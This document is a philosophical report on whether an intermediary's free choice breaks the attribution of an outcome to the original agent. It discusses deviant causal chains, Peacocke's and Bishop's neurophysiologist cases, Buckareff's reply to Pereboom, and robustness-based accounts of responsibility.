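# Does an Intermediary's Own Agency Break the Attribution of an Outcome to the Original Agent?

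## What does it mean to attribute an outcome to someone when another agent stands in between?

Attributing an outcome to someone can mean saying that they did it, that they caused it, or that they have to answer for it. Nobody needs to distinguish these meanings when a person hammers in a nail, but the distinction matters when the outcome comes about only because a second agent decided to act. Generals work through soldiers and clients through lawyers, and people now give tasks to AI systems that choose some of the steps themselves. Philosophers of action, legal theorists and moral philosophers have debated how the second agent's decision affects the connection between the outcome and the person who wanted it. In this report, the first agent is the one whose intention starts the chain, and the intermediary is whoever or whatever stands between that agent and the outcome.

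In *Deviant Causation and the Law*, Bernstein describes a case called Bad Shot, in which the link between the original agent and the outcome looks very weak. Assassin A, under orders to kill a man, shoots at him and misses. The noise wakes Assassin B, whom a different agency had sent independently, and B shoots the man dead. A wanted the man dead and fired in order to kill him, and the man would have lived if A's shot had not woken B.

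It seems wrong to say that A intentionally killed the victim, because B did that. But A probably did cause the death. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did, and A's shot meets that test. Bernstein thinks A should answer only for an attempt. The law has some difficulty supporting that conclusion, because a guilty intention, a guilty act and but-for causation are all present, and together they look like a completed crime.

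These questions involve three separate attributions. Attributing an action to the first agent means claiming that they brought the outcome about intentionally. Attributing causation means claiming that something they did was a cause of it. Attributing responsibility means claiming that they are answerable for it, whether through blame, punishment or compensation.

A person can also cause an outcome without being responsible for it in cases that don't involve assassins. In another of Bernstein's examples, Joe owns a fairground where the rollercoaster tracks have rusted away. A child about to ride notices the flaw, runs off to tell someone, trips and dies. Joe's negligence caused the death, but the law does not hold Joe responsible, since nobody could have foreseen a death of that kind. The child's own decision to run is a step between the negligence and the death, though Bernstein's explanation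 does not depend on it. Responsibility can also exist where nobody intended anything. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a Pennsylvania case, the operator of a speeding engine tried to avert a collision by reversing the throttle, shutting off the engine and jumping clear. The trains collided anyway, and the jolt restarted the engine, which struck and injured Bunting. The court let Bunting recover damages although nobody could have foreseen how the injury would happen.

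Bernstein rejects simplifying Bad Shot by denying that A caused the death. A caused B to shoot and B's shot caused the death, so the denial would mean that causation is not always transitive. But an accomplice who hands a partner the gun contributes to the crime, and does so only through what the partner then does with it. Anyone who says the causal chain stops at B also needs a principle for where causal chains stop in general, and it is hard to find one.

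Another way to avoid the problem is to say that A made it the case that the victim died, but did not kill him. Bernstein objects that killing is just one way of causing a death, so the choice of verb cannot explain why A is not a killer. That seems right as an objection to a proposed legal test. But the sentence about A is hard to improve on as a description of what happened, and it is what we would expect if saying that someone performed an action and saying that they caused an outcome are separate claims.

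### What makes something an intentional action

To explain why A did not intentionally kill anyone, we need an account of intentional action. The standard one is the causal theory of action, whose modern form comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, states it roughly as the claim that a piece of activity is an intentional action if and only if mental states that make sense of the activity also explain it and cause it in the right way.

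According to Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Davidson brought in causes because he thought that having a reason to do something is not enough to make it the reason one acts. Someone who wants exercise and also wants to post a letter may walk to the postbox for only one of these reasons. For Davidson, that is the reason that caused them to walk.

Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, finds two conditions in the theory: the agent's intention has to cause the behaviour, and what happens has to match what the agent had in mind well enough. Both conditions can hold even when the result is an accident. In the best-known example, from Davidson, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber knows that loosening the grip would achieve this. The want and the belief are so unnerving that the climber's hands loosen.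 That want and belief would have made sense of letting go, and they did cause it, but the climber neither chose to let go nor did so intentionally.

Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. An intention, or a want and belief like the climber's, causes what the agent had in mind, but in a way that keeps it from being an intentional action. Paul explains how to construct more examples, in which an intention triggers an involuntary bodily response and the circumstances are arranged so that the response happens to satisfy the intention.

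No account of what "in the right way" means has won general acceptance. Davidson despaired of spelling it out, and Keil thinks the despair was justified. Nothing in nature distinguishes normal causal chains from wayward ones. Comparing events with the agent's plan is of limited help, because hardly anything goes exactly to plan and every plan leaves most details open. For this reason, some philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe abandon the causal theory and define intentional action through the agent's own knowledge, gained without observation, of what he or she is doing. Paul argues that a mismatch between thought and deed then reappears in another form. Without an agreed definition of deviance, anyone who claims that a second agent's choice makes a causal chain deviant has to explain what in particular the choice spoils.

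The climber's chain also goes wrong at a different place from A's, and explaining where requires the distinction between basic and non-basic actions. A person does a basic action directly, such as moving a finger, and a non-basic action by doing something else, such as killing someone by pulling a trigger. Davidson concluded from this that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." On his view, a gunman who kills by moving a finger performs one action, not two, and "killing" describes the finger movement by its result.

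That is natural to say when a bullet or a poison does the rest, but when another person does, "nature" has to include that person's decision. Davidson saw this difficulty and considered a case in which Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford dead, with Smith also acting intentionally. Jones certainly did not shoot Clifford, but Davidson left open whether Jones killed him. If Jones's action caused the death, though, then on Davidson's view Jones caused it, even though Smith acted in between.

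Keil, using the philosopher John Bishop's terms, sorts deviant chains by the same boundary. Basic deviance, as in the climber's case, affects the link between the mental states and the basic action, while non-basic deviance affects the link between the basic action and its further effects. In the stock example of non-basic deviance, a gunman misses his intended victim, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim. The gunman intentionally pulled the trigger and shot at the victim, whereas the climber performed no action at all.

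The boundary depends on whether the odd events come after the agent has acted, not on whether they happen outside his body. Keil reports an example in which a man tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a drug that happens to be useless. He hurts himself so badly with the needle that he vomits, and the vomiting cures him. Everything odd here happens inside his body but after he has acted, so the case belongs with the pig example.

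Bad Shot belongs there too. A moved their finger as intended, so the shot is attributable to A, whatever else B's involvement prevents us from attributing to A.

### Where the second agent stands

Bishop also coined the term "heteromesial" for chains that pass through another agent. Buckareff quotes the definition from Bishop's book *Natural Agency*, where such a chain runs "from intention to matching behavior through the intentional actions of a second agent". The term comes from the Greek for "other" and "middle", and doesn't imply that the chain is deviant. Philosophers disagree about how many heteromesial chains are deviant. According to Buckareff, Myles Brand holds that all of them undermine the first agent's agency, while Bishop thinks that some do not.

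*Natural Agency, by John Bishop*, a review of Bishop's book, describes one of his harmless cases. A patient's artificial nerve snaps, and a neurophysiologist holds the ends together until someone can solder them. The chain from the patient's intention to the movement now runs through the neurophysiologist's deliberate act of holding on, but the patient is still the one who moves. The usual contrasting example is Christopher Peacocke's neurophysiologist, who reads a patient's intention and then decides to produce the movement that fits it.

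*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* distinguishes two cases. In the first, a second agent stands between my intention and my own body and helps produce what would be my basic action, for example by holding a nerve together. The paper calls such helpers "prosthetic agents". In the second, I have finished acting, and what I did leads a second agent to perform an action of their own, as when I wake an assassin. The paper calls these cases "interpersonal interactions", with a reference to the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

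The two settings raise different questions. If a second agent takes over my body, I may not have acted at all, and then nothing further could follow from an act of mine. If a second agent responds to what I have already done, I have clearly acted, and the dispute is over how many of the later events belong in a description of my act. Bishop's definition, which refers to matching behaviour, fits the bodily setting best. But the chain from A's intention to the victim's death also runs through a second agent's intentional action, so we can also ask whether that prevents us from attributing the death to A. An answer for one setting need not hold for the other, since someone could accept that Peacocke's neurophysiologist deprives the patient of an action and still insist that a person who hires a killer has done more than pay money.

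In Bad Shot, B made a free choice, and B also had no place in A's plan. Either fact might explain why the killing is not attributed to A, so the case alone cannot show that B's free choice is the reason. The legal doctrine of *novus actus interveniens* gives free choice a similar role, holding that a later person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain of causation.

Suppose nobody makes a choice after A fires, but the victim still dies in a way A didn't expect, because A's shot sets off a sound-triggered gun that a stranger had left pointing at him. The victim dies of a gunshot, much as A had wanted, yet it would be odd to say that A killed him intentionally. The buffalo case illustrates the same point with a stranger kind of death. However, an unexpected causal route doesn't always undo an attribution. In another of Bernstein's cases, Jane shoots at Jacintha, and the bullet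 ricochets off a slab of marble and kills her. Bernstein thinks Jane is arguably culpable for the death.

In another version of the case, A pays B to do the shooting, and B thinks it over and fires as agreed. B's act is no longer a surprise, and A is now a principal, meaning a first agent on whose instructions or authority the intermediary acts. The verdict that A merely attempted something was plausible when B was a stranger, but it is much less plausible here, even though B chose to shoot in both versions.

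It also matters what an intermediary chooses. Bernstein describes a gangster who shoots at Jelena, the leader of a rival gang, and misses. Someone on Jelena's side fires back, also misses, and kills Jelena. This second shooter chose to fire but did not choose her death, whereas B in Bad Shot chose both. Bernstein does not hold the first shooter culpable for the death in either case.

The question should therefore compare two cases in which the first agent's intention, the outcome, and how closely events followed the plan are the same. In the first case, one link between the agent and the outcome merely transmits, as a nerve or a bullet does. In the second, an agent who takes in the situation and decides what to do replaces that link. Does the replacement by itself change whether the first agent did it, caused it, or is responsible for it?

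Buckareff gives a partial answer for intermediaries that act within a person's body. Buckareff argues that a man keeps his agency when a reliable implant replaces damaged tissue in his brain and lets him make decisions, because the implant has no intentions and simply does the job of the tissue it replaced. The man loses his agency if neuroscientists steer the same process towards a result that they want. But neuroscientists who had pledged always to help him achieve his own goals, whatever they themselves wanted, would be like the implant, according to Buckareff, and would share responsibility with him for the decision. They would still be agents with intentions, and could presumably break the pledge. If Buckareff is right about them, an intermediary's ability to choose does not by itself settle whether an outcome can be attributed to the original agent, even when the intermediary acts inside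 that agent's head, and much depends on whose goals the choices serve.

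## If another agent moves my body as I intend, is the movement my action?

Suppose the patient in Peacocke's 1979 example intends to raise an arm. The neurophysiologist reads the intention, decides to go along with it, and stimulates exactly the nerves that will make the arm go up. The arm rises as the patient intended, and because the patient intended it. According to Buckareff, philosophers nevertheless widely agree that the patient has not raised it.

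In Bishop's contrasting case, an assistant only holds a connection together. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* describes the assistant as gripping wires. As in the neurophysiologist's case, the assistant acts intentionally and the arm's movement depends on the assistant, since the arm would not move if the wires separated. But it is hard to deny that this patient raises the arm.

Some causal theorists try to exclude deviant cases like Davidson's climber by requiring the movement to be sensitive to the content of the intention. If Peacocke's patient had intended to wave, the arm would have waved, whereas the climber's nervousness would have loosened his hands in much the same way however he had intended to let go. That requirement may exclude the climber, but it does not distinguish the two patients. The review *Natural Agency, by John Bishop* points out that in both of their cases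 a different intention would have produced a different movement. Something other than this sensitivity must therefore explain why only one of them seems to act.

### Excluding every chain through another person's intention

Peacocke dealt with the problem by stipulating that, for behaviour to be intentional, the causal chain leading to it "should not run through the intentions of another person". The idea is that agents must originate their own actions. Brand similarly held in 1984 that other people can guide, command, coerce or even hypnotise someone into acting, but that nobody can perform another person's action.

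Brand's principle is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle whether the patient acts. If the rising of the arm is the patient's action, done with the neurophysiologist's help, then nobody has performed anyone else's action. Peacocke's requirement implies that the patient doesn't act, but taken literally it rules out too much. The assistant with the wires also has an intention, and the chain runs through it, so the assistant's patient wouldn't act either.

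*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* criticises the exclusion as arbitrary and inconsistent with the causal theory, which otherwise lets causal chains run through actions as readily as through wires and nerves. A causal theorist could also restore consistency by accepting that Peacocke's patient acts. The paper mentions this option but drops it because strong intuitions count against it. Those intuitions give us a reason to look for an explanation of them, but they don't provide one.

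Four years before Peacocke's example, Pears developed a similar case more instructively in *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*. A gunman is about to squeeze the trigger, unaware that an accident has severed the nerve to his finger. At that moment a flash of lightning induces a current in the nerve beyond the break, and the finger moves exactly as he intended. He has not moved it, because the lightning is a coincidence. Pears then supposes that the impulse from the gunman's own brain attracts the lightning, so that he does cause the movement, but only by a fluke.

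In Pears's next case, the connection is no longer a fluke. A physiologist always observes the impulse in the patient's nerve and always reproduces it on the far side of the break. The chain starts in the right place and works every time, so it may even be more robust than a healthy but delicate nerve, in that it survives more changes in circumstances. Pears still denies that the movement is the patient's intentional basic action. He thinks that a patient does act when a prosthetic device bridges the gap, so the abnormal route cannot be the reason. Such a device is an "action-aid", comparable to a hearing aid. The physiologist and his apparatus are not an action-aid, because the apparatus is not regularly attached to the patient's body and works only through the physiologist's agency.

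Peacocke's neurophysiologist is better compared with a prosthesis than with the wire-holder. He differs from the wire-holder in two ways, because he produces a new nerve impulse and also decides which impulse to produce. A prosthesis that picks up the patient's impulse and generates a matching one also produces a new impulse, but it decides nothing. If the patient acts with the help of that prosthesis, then a new impulse doesn't stop the movement from being the patient's action, and the neurophysiologist's deciding is probably what makes his case different.

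Pears's appeal to attachment to the body seems weaker than his appeal to the physiologist's agency. If the apparatus were permanently strapped to the patient but the physiologist still controlled it, the movements would hardly become the patient's actions. But dependence on the physiologist's agency can't be the whole answer either, because the wire-holder also exercises agency in helping. Pears requires a device to be in some sense part of the patient and "operated by himself alone", and by that standard the wire-holder's patient would not act. We therefore need to say which exercises of a helper's agency prevent a movement from being the patient's action.

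### Bishop on preemption and feedback

Bishop holds that a second agent prevents the movement from being the patient's action only by preempting the patient, which means taking over control of what the body does. In Peacocke's case, once the patient has formed the intention, the neurophysiologist alone decides whether to start the stimulation, so the patient has at best indirect control over the arm. The wire-holder does not take over control and is, in Bishop's image, a cog in the mechanism through which the patient exercises direct control.

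Bishop could not rest the distinction on what is "up to the neurophysiologist", because that phrase seems to invoke agency, and his book aimed to explain action entirely through events causing other events, without treating agency as a basic ingredient. He therefore looked for a physical difference between the cases, and found one in feedback. Many actions take time, and the agent adjusts them along the way using signals about the position of the limbs. Bishop's condition is that if the mechanism involves such feedback, the signals must return to the agent's own central mental processes, if they return to anyone's. In the wire-holder case the signals still reach the patient, whereas in Peacocke's case they go to the neurophysiologist.

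Bishop called this the "Final Breakthrough", but it faces counterexamples from both directions. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* modifies Peacocke's case so that the neurophysiologist also passes the feedback signals on to the patient's brain. Bishop cannot object that the signals pass through a person, because he accepts that the assistant carries signals the other way. The patient receives the feedback, so the condition is met, but the neurophysiologist still decides how the arm moves.

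The reverse case comes from *Natural Agency, by John Bishop*. Suppose the friendly helper who holds the nerve ends together must keep adjusting the grip by watching how the patient moves. If feedback goes to both the helper and the patient, the case may still meet Bishop's condition as worded, since the patient does get the signals. If it goes only to the helper, the condition fails. But the helper is doing what a self-adjusting device soldered between the nerve ends would do, and nobody would think such a device ended the patient's agency.

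A third difficulty arises even without a second agent. Someone might guide a limb by watching mirrors and misleading images, and succeed by accident. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* mentions a 1963 experiment in which T. I. Nielsen showed people another person's hand moving in exact step with their own, and they firmly believed they were watching and guiding their own hand. Bishop could require the signals to come from the movement itself, but he would then have to say when information comes from its source in the right way, which is the problem of deviance again, now in the theory of knowledge.

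These counterexamples work because feedback is only information. Suppose that Peacocke's patient learns, through the neurophysiologist, that the arm is drifting to the left, and forms the intention to correct it. The arm changes course only if the neurophysiologist decides to make the correction. When the wire-holder's patient forms the same intention, the correction happens unless the assistant lets go. The first patient knows what the arm is doing but can't affect it without somebody else's decision. The notion of preemption captures this difference between the patients, but the feedback condition does not. This is a serious problem for Bishop, who wanted the condition to make talk of what is up to whom unnecessary. It matters less to someone who only wants to know which patients act.

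Later causal theorists have not clearly done better. The usual causal account of how agents guide their actions treats the agent as a system of interacting parts. Aguilar (2020) finds, in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, that this account also falls short.

### Whose process is it?

Another approach is to accept that the movement in Peacocke's case is an exercise of agency and ask whose agency it is. Stout (2007), in *Two ways to understand causality in agency*, gives the example of wind blowing open a window, which hits a button and starts a tumble dryer that dries the washing. The wind caused the washing to be dry but did not dry it, because the drying belonged to the workings of the dryer. Similarly, on Stout's account, an agent does something intentionally only if the result belongs to the working of a mechanism that is the agent's own and tends to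 produce whatever the agent's goal requires.

Stout applies this to an example from Robert Audi. Tom intends to look at his watch to cut a conversation short. Ann, who likes to think that she makes people do what they would do anyway, presses some buttons, and Tom looks at his watch just when and how he was going to, noticing nothing. Stout holds that the movement belongs to a goal-directed mechanism, but that the mechanism is Ann's, even though Tom's body is part of it. Stout admits that what makes a mechanism belong to one person and not another remains unexplained, but calls this a challenge to the approach, not an objection.

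A variation on the example helps more than the theory does. Ann now waits, ready to intervene only if Tom is not about to look at his watch. He decides to look, and she does nothing. Following Harry Frankfurt, Stout holds Tom responsible for looking, even though Ann would have made him look if he had not decided to. So merely having the power to determine what someone's body does doesn't reduce that person's responsibility for what it does. The wire-holder, who could let go at any moment, has this kind of power but doesn't use it, whereas Peacocke's neurophysiologist uses his every time the arm moves.

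Buckareff offers a fuller account of ownership, on which agents are functionally integrated systems with causal powers and an exercise of intentional agency is a process that meets two conditions. The first is endogenous initiation (initiation from within), which requires the process to begin with the agent acquiring an intention in response to reasons, rather than by accident. The second is endogenous guidance, which requires the agent to steer the process until the intention is carried out, responding to whatever comes up along the way. Peacocke's patient meets the first condition by forming the intention, but fails the second because the neurophysiologist does all the steering.

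These conditions rest on a view about what makes a process the kind it is. Buckareff argues that if someone swallows poison and then receives an antidote, the poisoning becomes a different process, the neutralising of a poison, because new causal powers have joined in. Another agent's powers can likewise turn what would have been the patient's action into something else. Taken alone, this argument would rule out too much, since the wire-holder also brings new powers to the process. Buckareff allows that two different processes can share a goal, as when a chemist neutralises hydrochloric acid with either of two substances. He adds that outside powers stop a process from being the agent's action particularly when the agent isn't knowingly cooperating with the other party. The guidance condition seems to be what separates the neurophysiologist from the wire-holder, with the theory of processes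 as background.

Buckareff developed the account to answer an argument about free will by the philosopher Derk Pereboom. In Pereboom's Case 1, neuroscientists press a button that makes a man named Plum reason more selfishly, knowing that this will lead him to decide to murder White. In Case 2, neuroscientists built Plum and programmed him to be often selfish. In Case 3, his upbringing made him that way, and in Case 4, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier events determine everything. Pereboom claims that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, that there is no relevant difference between any case and the next, and that Plum is therefore not responsible in Case 4 either.

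Buckareff replies that Case 1 has the same structure as Peacocke's example. In both, the first agent forms an intention, and outsiders detect it and bring about a result they intend by working directly on the nervous system. Plum begins the process by intending to make up his mind about whether to kill White, but the neuroscientists guide it to its end. Buckareff concludes that Plum makes no decision at all in Case 1, whereas Pereboom thinks he makes an unfree one. Nothing comparable happens in Case 4, so Pereboom's argument fails. Determinism doesn't explain Plum's loss of agency, since he would lose it even if the neuroscientists' influence only made the decision more likely.

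One objection is that Peacocke's neurophysiologist wants exactly what the patient wants, while Plum only wants to make up his mind. Buckareff answers with a case in which Maria intends to give money to Oxfam, and Mary, a neuroscientist, makes sure that Maria gives to some famine charity. Their intentions differ, but Mary has still taken over. Pereboom points out that everyday events also affect how we reason. Someone whose team has just lost may think more selfishly for a while and still be an agent. Buckareff replies that in such a case nobody is steering the person's thoughts towards a result, and the person is responding to a feature of the world.

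The comparison with Peacocke's case is still looser than Buckareff suggests. After Peacocke's patient forms the intention, nothing that belongs to the patient guides the movement. Plum, however, still deliberates with his own reasons and powers of reasoning after outsiders have changed how much some of those reasons weigh. Timing also matters, because the earlier the interference, the more it resembles bad news about the team, except that somebody planned it. In Pereboom's version, the neuroscientists press the button just before Plum starts to deliberate, whereas in Buckareff's retelling they act on his brain after he has begun.

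Pears gives the opposite verdict on a related case, in which an experimenter stimulates someone's cortex and so triggers the brain event that starts a movement. Pears thinks the person still originates an intentional action, but concedes that the case strains the concept. For Pears, then, the movement can still be the person's action if a second agent intervenes before the act of will, but not if the second agent carries out that act of will afterwards. Buckareff's conditions explain Peacocke's case well, but it is much less clear that they show that Plum did nothing.

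### A device that acts for its designer

Buckareff denies that an intermediary has to make a decision to prevent a movement from being the original agent's action, contrary to what the discussion so far suggests. Suppose an ill-intentioned neurosurgeon has implanted a fail-safe device in a patient's brain. The device isn't an agent and has no intentions, but its program carries out the patient's intentions when they agree with the surgeon's. If the device intervenes in what would otherwise have been the patient's action, Buckareff says, the patient does not act, because the device is implementing the surgeon's intentions by proxy.

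The reliable implant, which leaves Plum's agency intact, has no intentions, and neither does the surgeon's device. On a given occasion, the two might produce the same impulse in response to the same intention. Acting as somebody's proxy can't be the whole difference, because the implant also carries out its designer's intention that Plum be able to make decisions. The difference must lie in what the designers wanted. How the implant operates depends only on what Plum is trying to do, while the surgeon's device also depends on whether the surgeon would approve.

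Needing someone else's approval for a movement probably isn't enough to stop it from being my action. If an assistant holds the wires together only for movements he likes, and he likes this one, the patient's own signal crosses and the arm goes up. We would naturally say that the patient raised the arm and the assistant allowed it, much as a prisoner walks out through a door that a guard has agreed to open. Buckareff's device also executes the intention, but a prosthesis may do that too. Neither executing a movement nor screening it for somebody else seems enough on its own to defeat the action, so the verdict on the device must depend on the combination. The combination might matter, but the remark about proxies doesn't explain why.

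Pereboom imagines a machine that arose spontaneously, without an intelligent designer, and that manipulates Plum as the neuroscientists do. He thinks Plum would not be responsible in this case either. The machine is not a proxy for any designer, so if Plum still fails to act, the reason must be that something outside him steers the process, whether or not an agent is behind it. Buckareff's guidance condition could support that conclusion, but the second agent's intentions would then play no part in the explanation. If Plum does act, then whether an agent controls him matters a great deal. Intuitions about spontaneously generated machines are probably too weak to settle whether he acts.

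### A policy of matching and a pledge to help

The surgeon's device has no choice but serves another person's goals. The opposite case is a helper who can choose but whose choices always serve the patient's goals, and Bishop and Buckareff appear to disagree about it. Bishop imagines a neurophysiologist who has a general policy of matching the patient's intentions. He thinks the policy makes no difference, because it is still "wholly up to the neurophysiologist to decide how my body is to move". Pears's physiologist, who always reproduces the impulse, gets the same verdict. Buckareff quotes Bishop's remark with approval, but he compares the neuroscientists who have pledged to help with the reliable implant.

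Buckareff cites Bishop in support here, and the cited pages begin with the one on which Bishop dismisses the policy. The citation supports less than it may seem to, because it follows the statement that Plum and the neuroscientists would share responsibility for the decision, not the comparison with the implant. Bishop could accept shared responsibility without accepting that comparison.

The difference between a revocable policy and a binding pledge does not seem to reconcile the two, because it does not change the causal facts. Someone who makes a pledge gives another person a claim on what they do, as a lawyer does on agreeing to carry out a client's instructions, while someone who adopts a policy can drop it without wronging anyone. But even with a pledge, what happens in Plum's brain still depends on whether the neuroscientists keep it.

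Revocability would be a poor test anyway, because the wire-holder can also change his mind at any moment, and his patient still acts. The difference is that the policy-follower has to choose a particular stimulation for each movement, even if he always chooses the one that matches, whereas the wire-holder chooses only to hold on, which leaves open which movement will follow. Now suppose that the neurophysiologist sets his equipment to match every intention automatically, locks it and goes home. His choices no longer come between intention and movement, and the patient has a prosthesis. This is because the equipment is locked, and it would be true even if he had never promised anything.

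A pledge may also matter because the patient can know about it and rely on it. In a manuscript of the same paper, Buckareff notes that Plum in Case 1 is unaware of the neuroscientists, so any responsiveness to feedback would not be a cooperative venture. A patient who relies on a pledge is cooperating. But a neurophysiologist could equally announce a policy, and the patient could rely on that. The important difference would then be between open and secret help, not between pledges and policies.

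An example from Pears shows what the patient's knowledge could add. A child is born with all his motor nerves severed just outside the cortex. A therapist connects the broken ends to dials and calls for different impulses by name, and the child learns to send them. He keeps sending them after the dials are disconnected. Pears thinks the child's basic action would be producing these effects in his own nervous system. He also thinks that if surgeons later repaired the nerves, the child would at first regard his limbs as a set of tools.

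A patient who knows about the neurophysiologist could use him in the same way. The patient sends an impulse in order to get the arm raised, the neurophysiologist reads it and keeps his word, and the arm goes up. Raising the arm is then not the patient's basic action, so Bishop is right that the patient's control over it is indirect. But raising the arm can still be a non-basic action that the patient performs by sending the impulse, and both the patient and the neurophysiologist can be responsible for it.

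Peacocke's patient doesn't seem to be in that position, because he tries to raise his arm in the ordinary way. Buckareff claims more than this with his comparison to the implant, since an implant leaves the decision entirely Plum's own and bears no responsibility for it. Helpers who share the responsibility still make their own choices, however faithfully. Their choices can prevent raising an arm from being the patient's basic action, but the patient may still have intentionally got the arm raised through someone else.

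## Is it the intermediary's choice or its unreliability that matters?

A human intermediary is often less reliable than a mechanical one, since a person can lose interest, take a bribe or have second thoughts. So when an outcome seems less attributable to the original agent because a person helped bring it about, the reason may be the helper's choice or only the helper's unreliability.

To tell these explanations apart, suppose that Nora wants to flood a neighbour's cellar and presses a button. In one version, the button sends a current along a wire to a pump. In another, it lights a lamp in the pump room, where an assistant who knows the plan decides whether to start the pump. Each kind of link comes in a good and a bad form:

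| | Works 99 times in 100 | Works 60 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No choice in between | Sound wire | Frayed wire |
| A choice in between | Loyal assistant | Fickle assistant |

Suppose the cellar floods in all four cases. With either wire, Nora started the pump. She was luckier with the frayed one, but a 60% success rate is no reason to deny that she did what she set out to do. With either assistant, the assistant started the pump and Nora caused it to be started. In these cases, then, who started the pump depends on whether the intermediary is a wire or a person, not on how reliable it is.

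The attribution of causation seems to be the same in all four cases. Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, imagines someone who connects a bomb to a device that sets it off at random, with a probability the person chooses. However low that probability is, if the bomb goes off, connecting it caused the explosion, because the explosion would have been far less likely otherwise. Lewis thinks an act can even cause an effect that it made less likely. Suppose someone throws a switch that shuts down a reliable system and starts an unreliable one, which happens to produce the effect. Throwing the switch caused the effect because it started the events that led to it. By the same reasoning, Nora still causes the flood if she sends the loyal assistant home and calls in the fickle one.

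The question is harder to settle for responsibility. Nora intended the flood every time, and it would be odd to blame her less because her wire was frayed. But some philosophers think responsibility depends on how firmly an act is connected to its result, which they call robustness. They would object that a success rate is too crude a measure of robustness, because a wire and a person could both work 99 times in 100 and still differ in it.

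### Robustness and probability

A cause is robust if it would still have produced its effect had the circumstances been different. Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher James Woodward, who developed the idea from earlier work by Lewis. A shot to the heart kills in almost any circumstances, while a shot to the leg kills only if, for example, no emergency help is available. If both victims die, both shots were causes of death, but only the shot to the heart was a robust cause.

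Robust causes usually succeed more often, but two causes can succeed equally often and differ in robustness. Suppose ten supervisors share the shifts in Nora's pump room equally, and her assistant is willing to start the pump under all but one of them. In another pump room, one supervisor works 90% of the shifts and nine others share the rest, and the assistant is willing to start the pump only under the regular supervisor. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that supervisor *i* is on duty, and let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the assistant would then start the pump and 0 if not. The success rate is the sum of *p*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ, while robustness, counted in the simplest way, is the sum of *s*ᵢ divided by ten.

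- First pump room: the success rate is 9 × 0.1 × 1 = 90%, and the robustness is 9/10.
- Second pump room: the success rate is 1 × 0.9 × 1 = 90%, and the robustness is 1/10.

Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, give a medical example in which the effect is a matter of chance. Patients have one of two equally likely background conditions, and 20% recover without treatment. One drug raises the recovery rate to 60% in both conditions. Another cures every patient with the first condition but leaves the rate at 20% for those with the second. Both drugs have an overall success rate of 60%, but the first is more robust. For a patient with the first condition, however, the less robust drug makes the bigger difference, because it raises the chance of recovery by 80 percentage points rather than 40.

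One weakness of counting circumstances is that the result depends on how we divide them up. If we split the regular supervisor's shifts into nine equal groups and count each group as a separate circumstance, the second assistant is willing in nine circumstances out of eighteen. The robustness rises from a tenth to a half, although nothing in the pump room has changed. Usher suggests measuring the fraction of similar possible worlds in which the effect still occurs, or the distance to the nearest one in which it doesn't, but both measures need a standard of similarity.

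Psychologists have studied which changes in circumstances people consider when they judge causes. In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, Knobe describes a girl with genes for dark skin who cannot read because her society denies education to people with dark skin. Her genes made a difference to her literacy, but most of us resist calling them the cause, because the connection would disappear in a society without racism. Knobe argues that we consider that alternative because it would be better, even if we think it very unlikely. Woodward replies that whether a connection survives a given change is objective, while our values influence which changes we consider. That seems a reasonable defence of the concept, but it also means that we can't call an assistant a less robust link than a wire without specifying which changes count.

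### Why a free intermediary might weaken the connection

Hitchcock's *Of Humean Bondage* (2003) quotes a passage in which Lewis is sure that acts of his have caused "ever so many people to die" through long chains of dependence. Presumably he did not kill them. According to Blomberg's *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Fred Dretske held that killing someone differs from causing their death because a killing requires the death to depend robustly on what the killer does. If the death also depends on another person's free decision, it will usually not depend robustly enough on the first agent's act for that act to count as a killing, because free people have many other desires and can easily learn something that changes their minds.

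According to Usher, the more robustly people's intentions and beliefs led to an outcome, the more responsible they are for it. Suppose A wants B dead. A might shoot B once in the heart, shoot B repeatedly until sure that B is dead, or let B flee through a jungle where one traveller in ten dies. If B dies in every case, Usher finds A most responsible for the repeated shots, less responsible for the single shot, and least responsible in the jungle case.

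Usher traces responsibility back to the earliest robust source and no further. What happened before a decision rarely makes its outcome robust, because a small difference can tip the decision either way while someone is making it. Usher considers a friend who advises Plum, the murderer in Pereboom's cases, to kill White. Unless the advice is part of a systematic indoctrination, it has no robust effect on what Plum intends, so it doesn't reduce his responsibility. On this account, the friend's part in the murder is small because advice is a weak influence, and the explanation doesn't require Plum's decision to be free in some further sense.

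According to Tierney and Glick's *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that an agent is responsible only for outcomes of which that agent is the causal source, meaning the earlier factor with the strongest "causal invariance" relation to the outcome. Invariance has two parts, which Tierney and Glick call reliability and stability. The relation is reliable if changes in the factor predict changes in the outcome over a wide range when the background stays the same. It is stable if the prediction also holds under many changes in the background. Other writers call stability robustness. Reliability in this sense is unrelated to how often a wire or an assistant works.

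Blomberg argues that a free intermediary acts on a large web of beliefs and desires, only a small part of which the first agent has usually influenced. The intermediary's own intention is therefore normally the most robust cause of what the intermediary does. In such cases, the intermediary is the causal source and the first agent is not fully responsible.

Tierney and Glick object with a case of ordinary employment. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the boss's enemy on a Thursday evening and does so. The assassin could have chosen many other methods and times, each of which would have predicted a different murder, so the assassin's decision is the more reliable cause in this sense. The boss's decision is the more stable cause, because the pay would have kept the assassin at work through bad weather or a cold, and the boss could have hired someone else if this assassin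 had failed. If a causal source must be both the most reliable and the most stable cause, this murder has none, and neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible for it. Requiring only reliability would excuse the boss, and requiring only stability would excuse the assassin.

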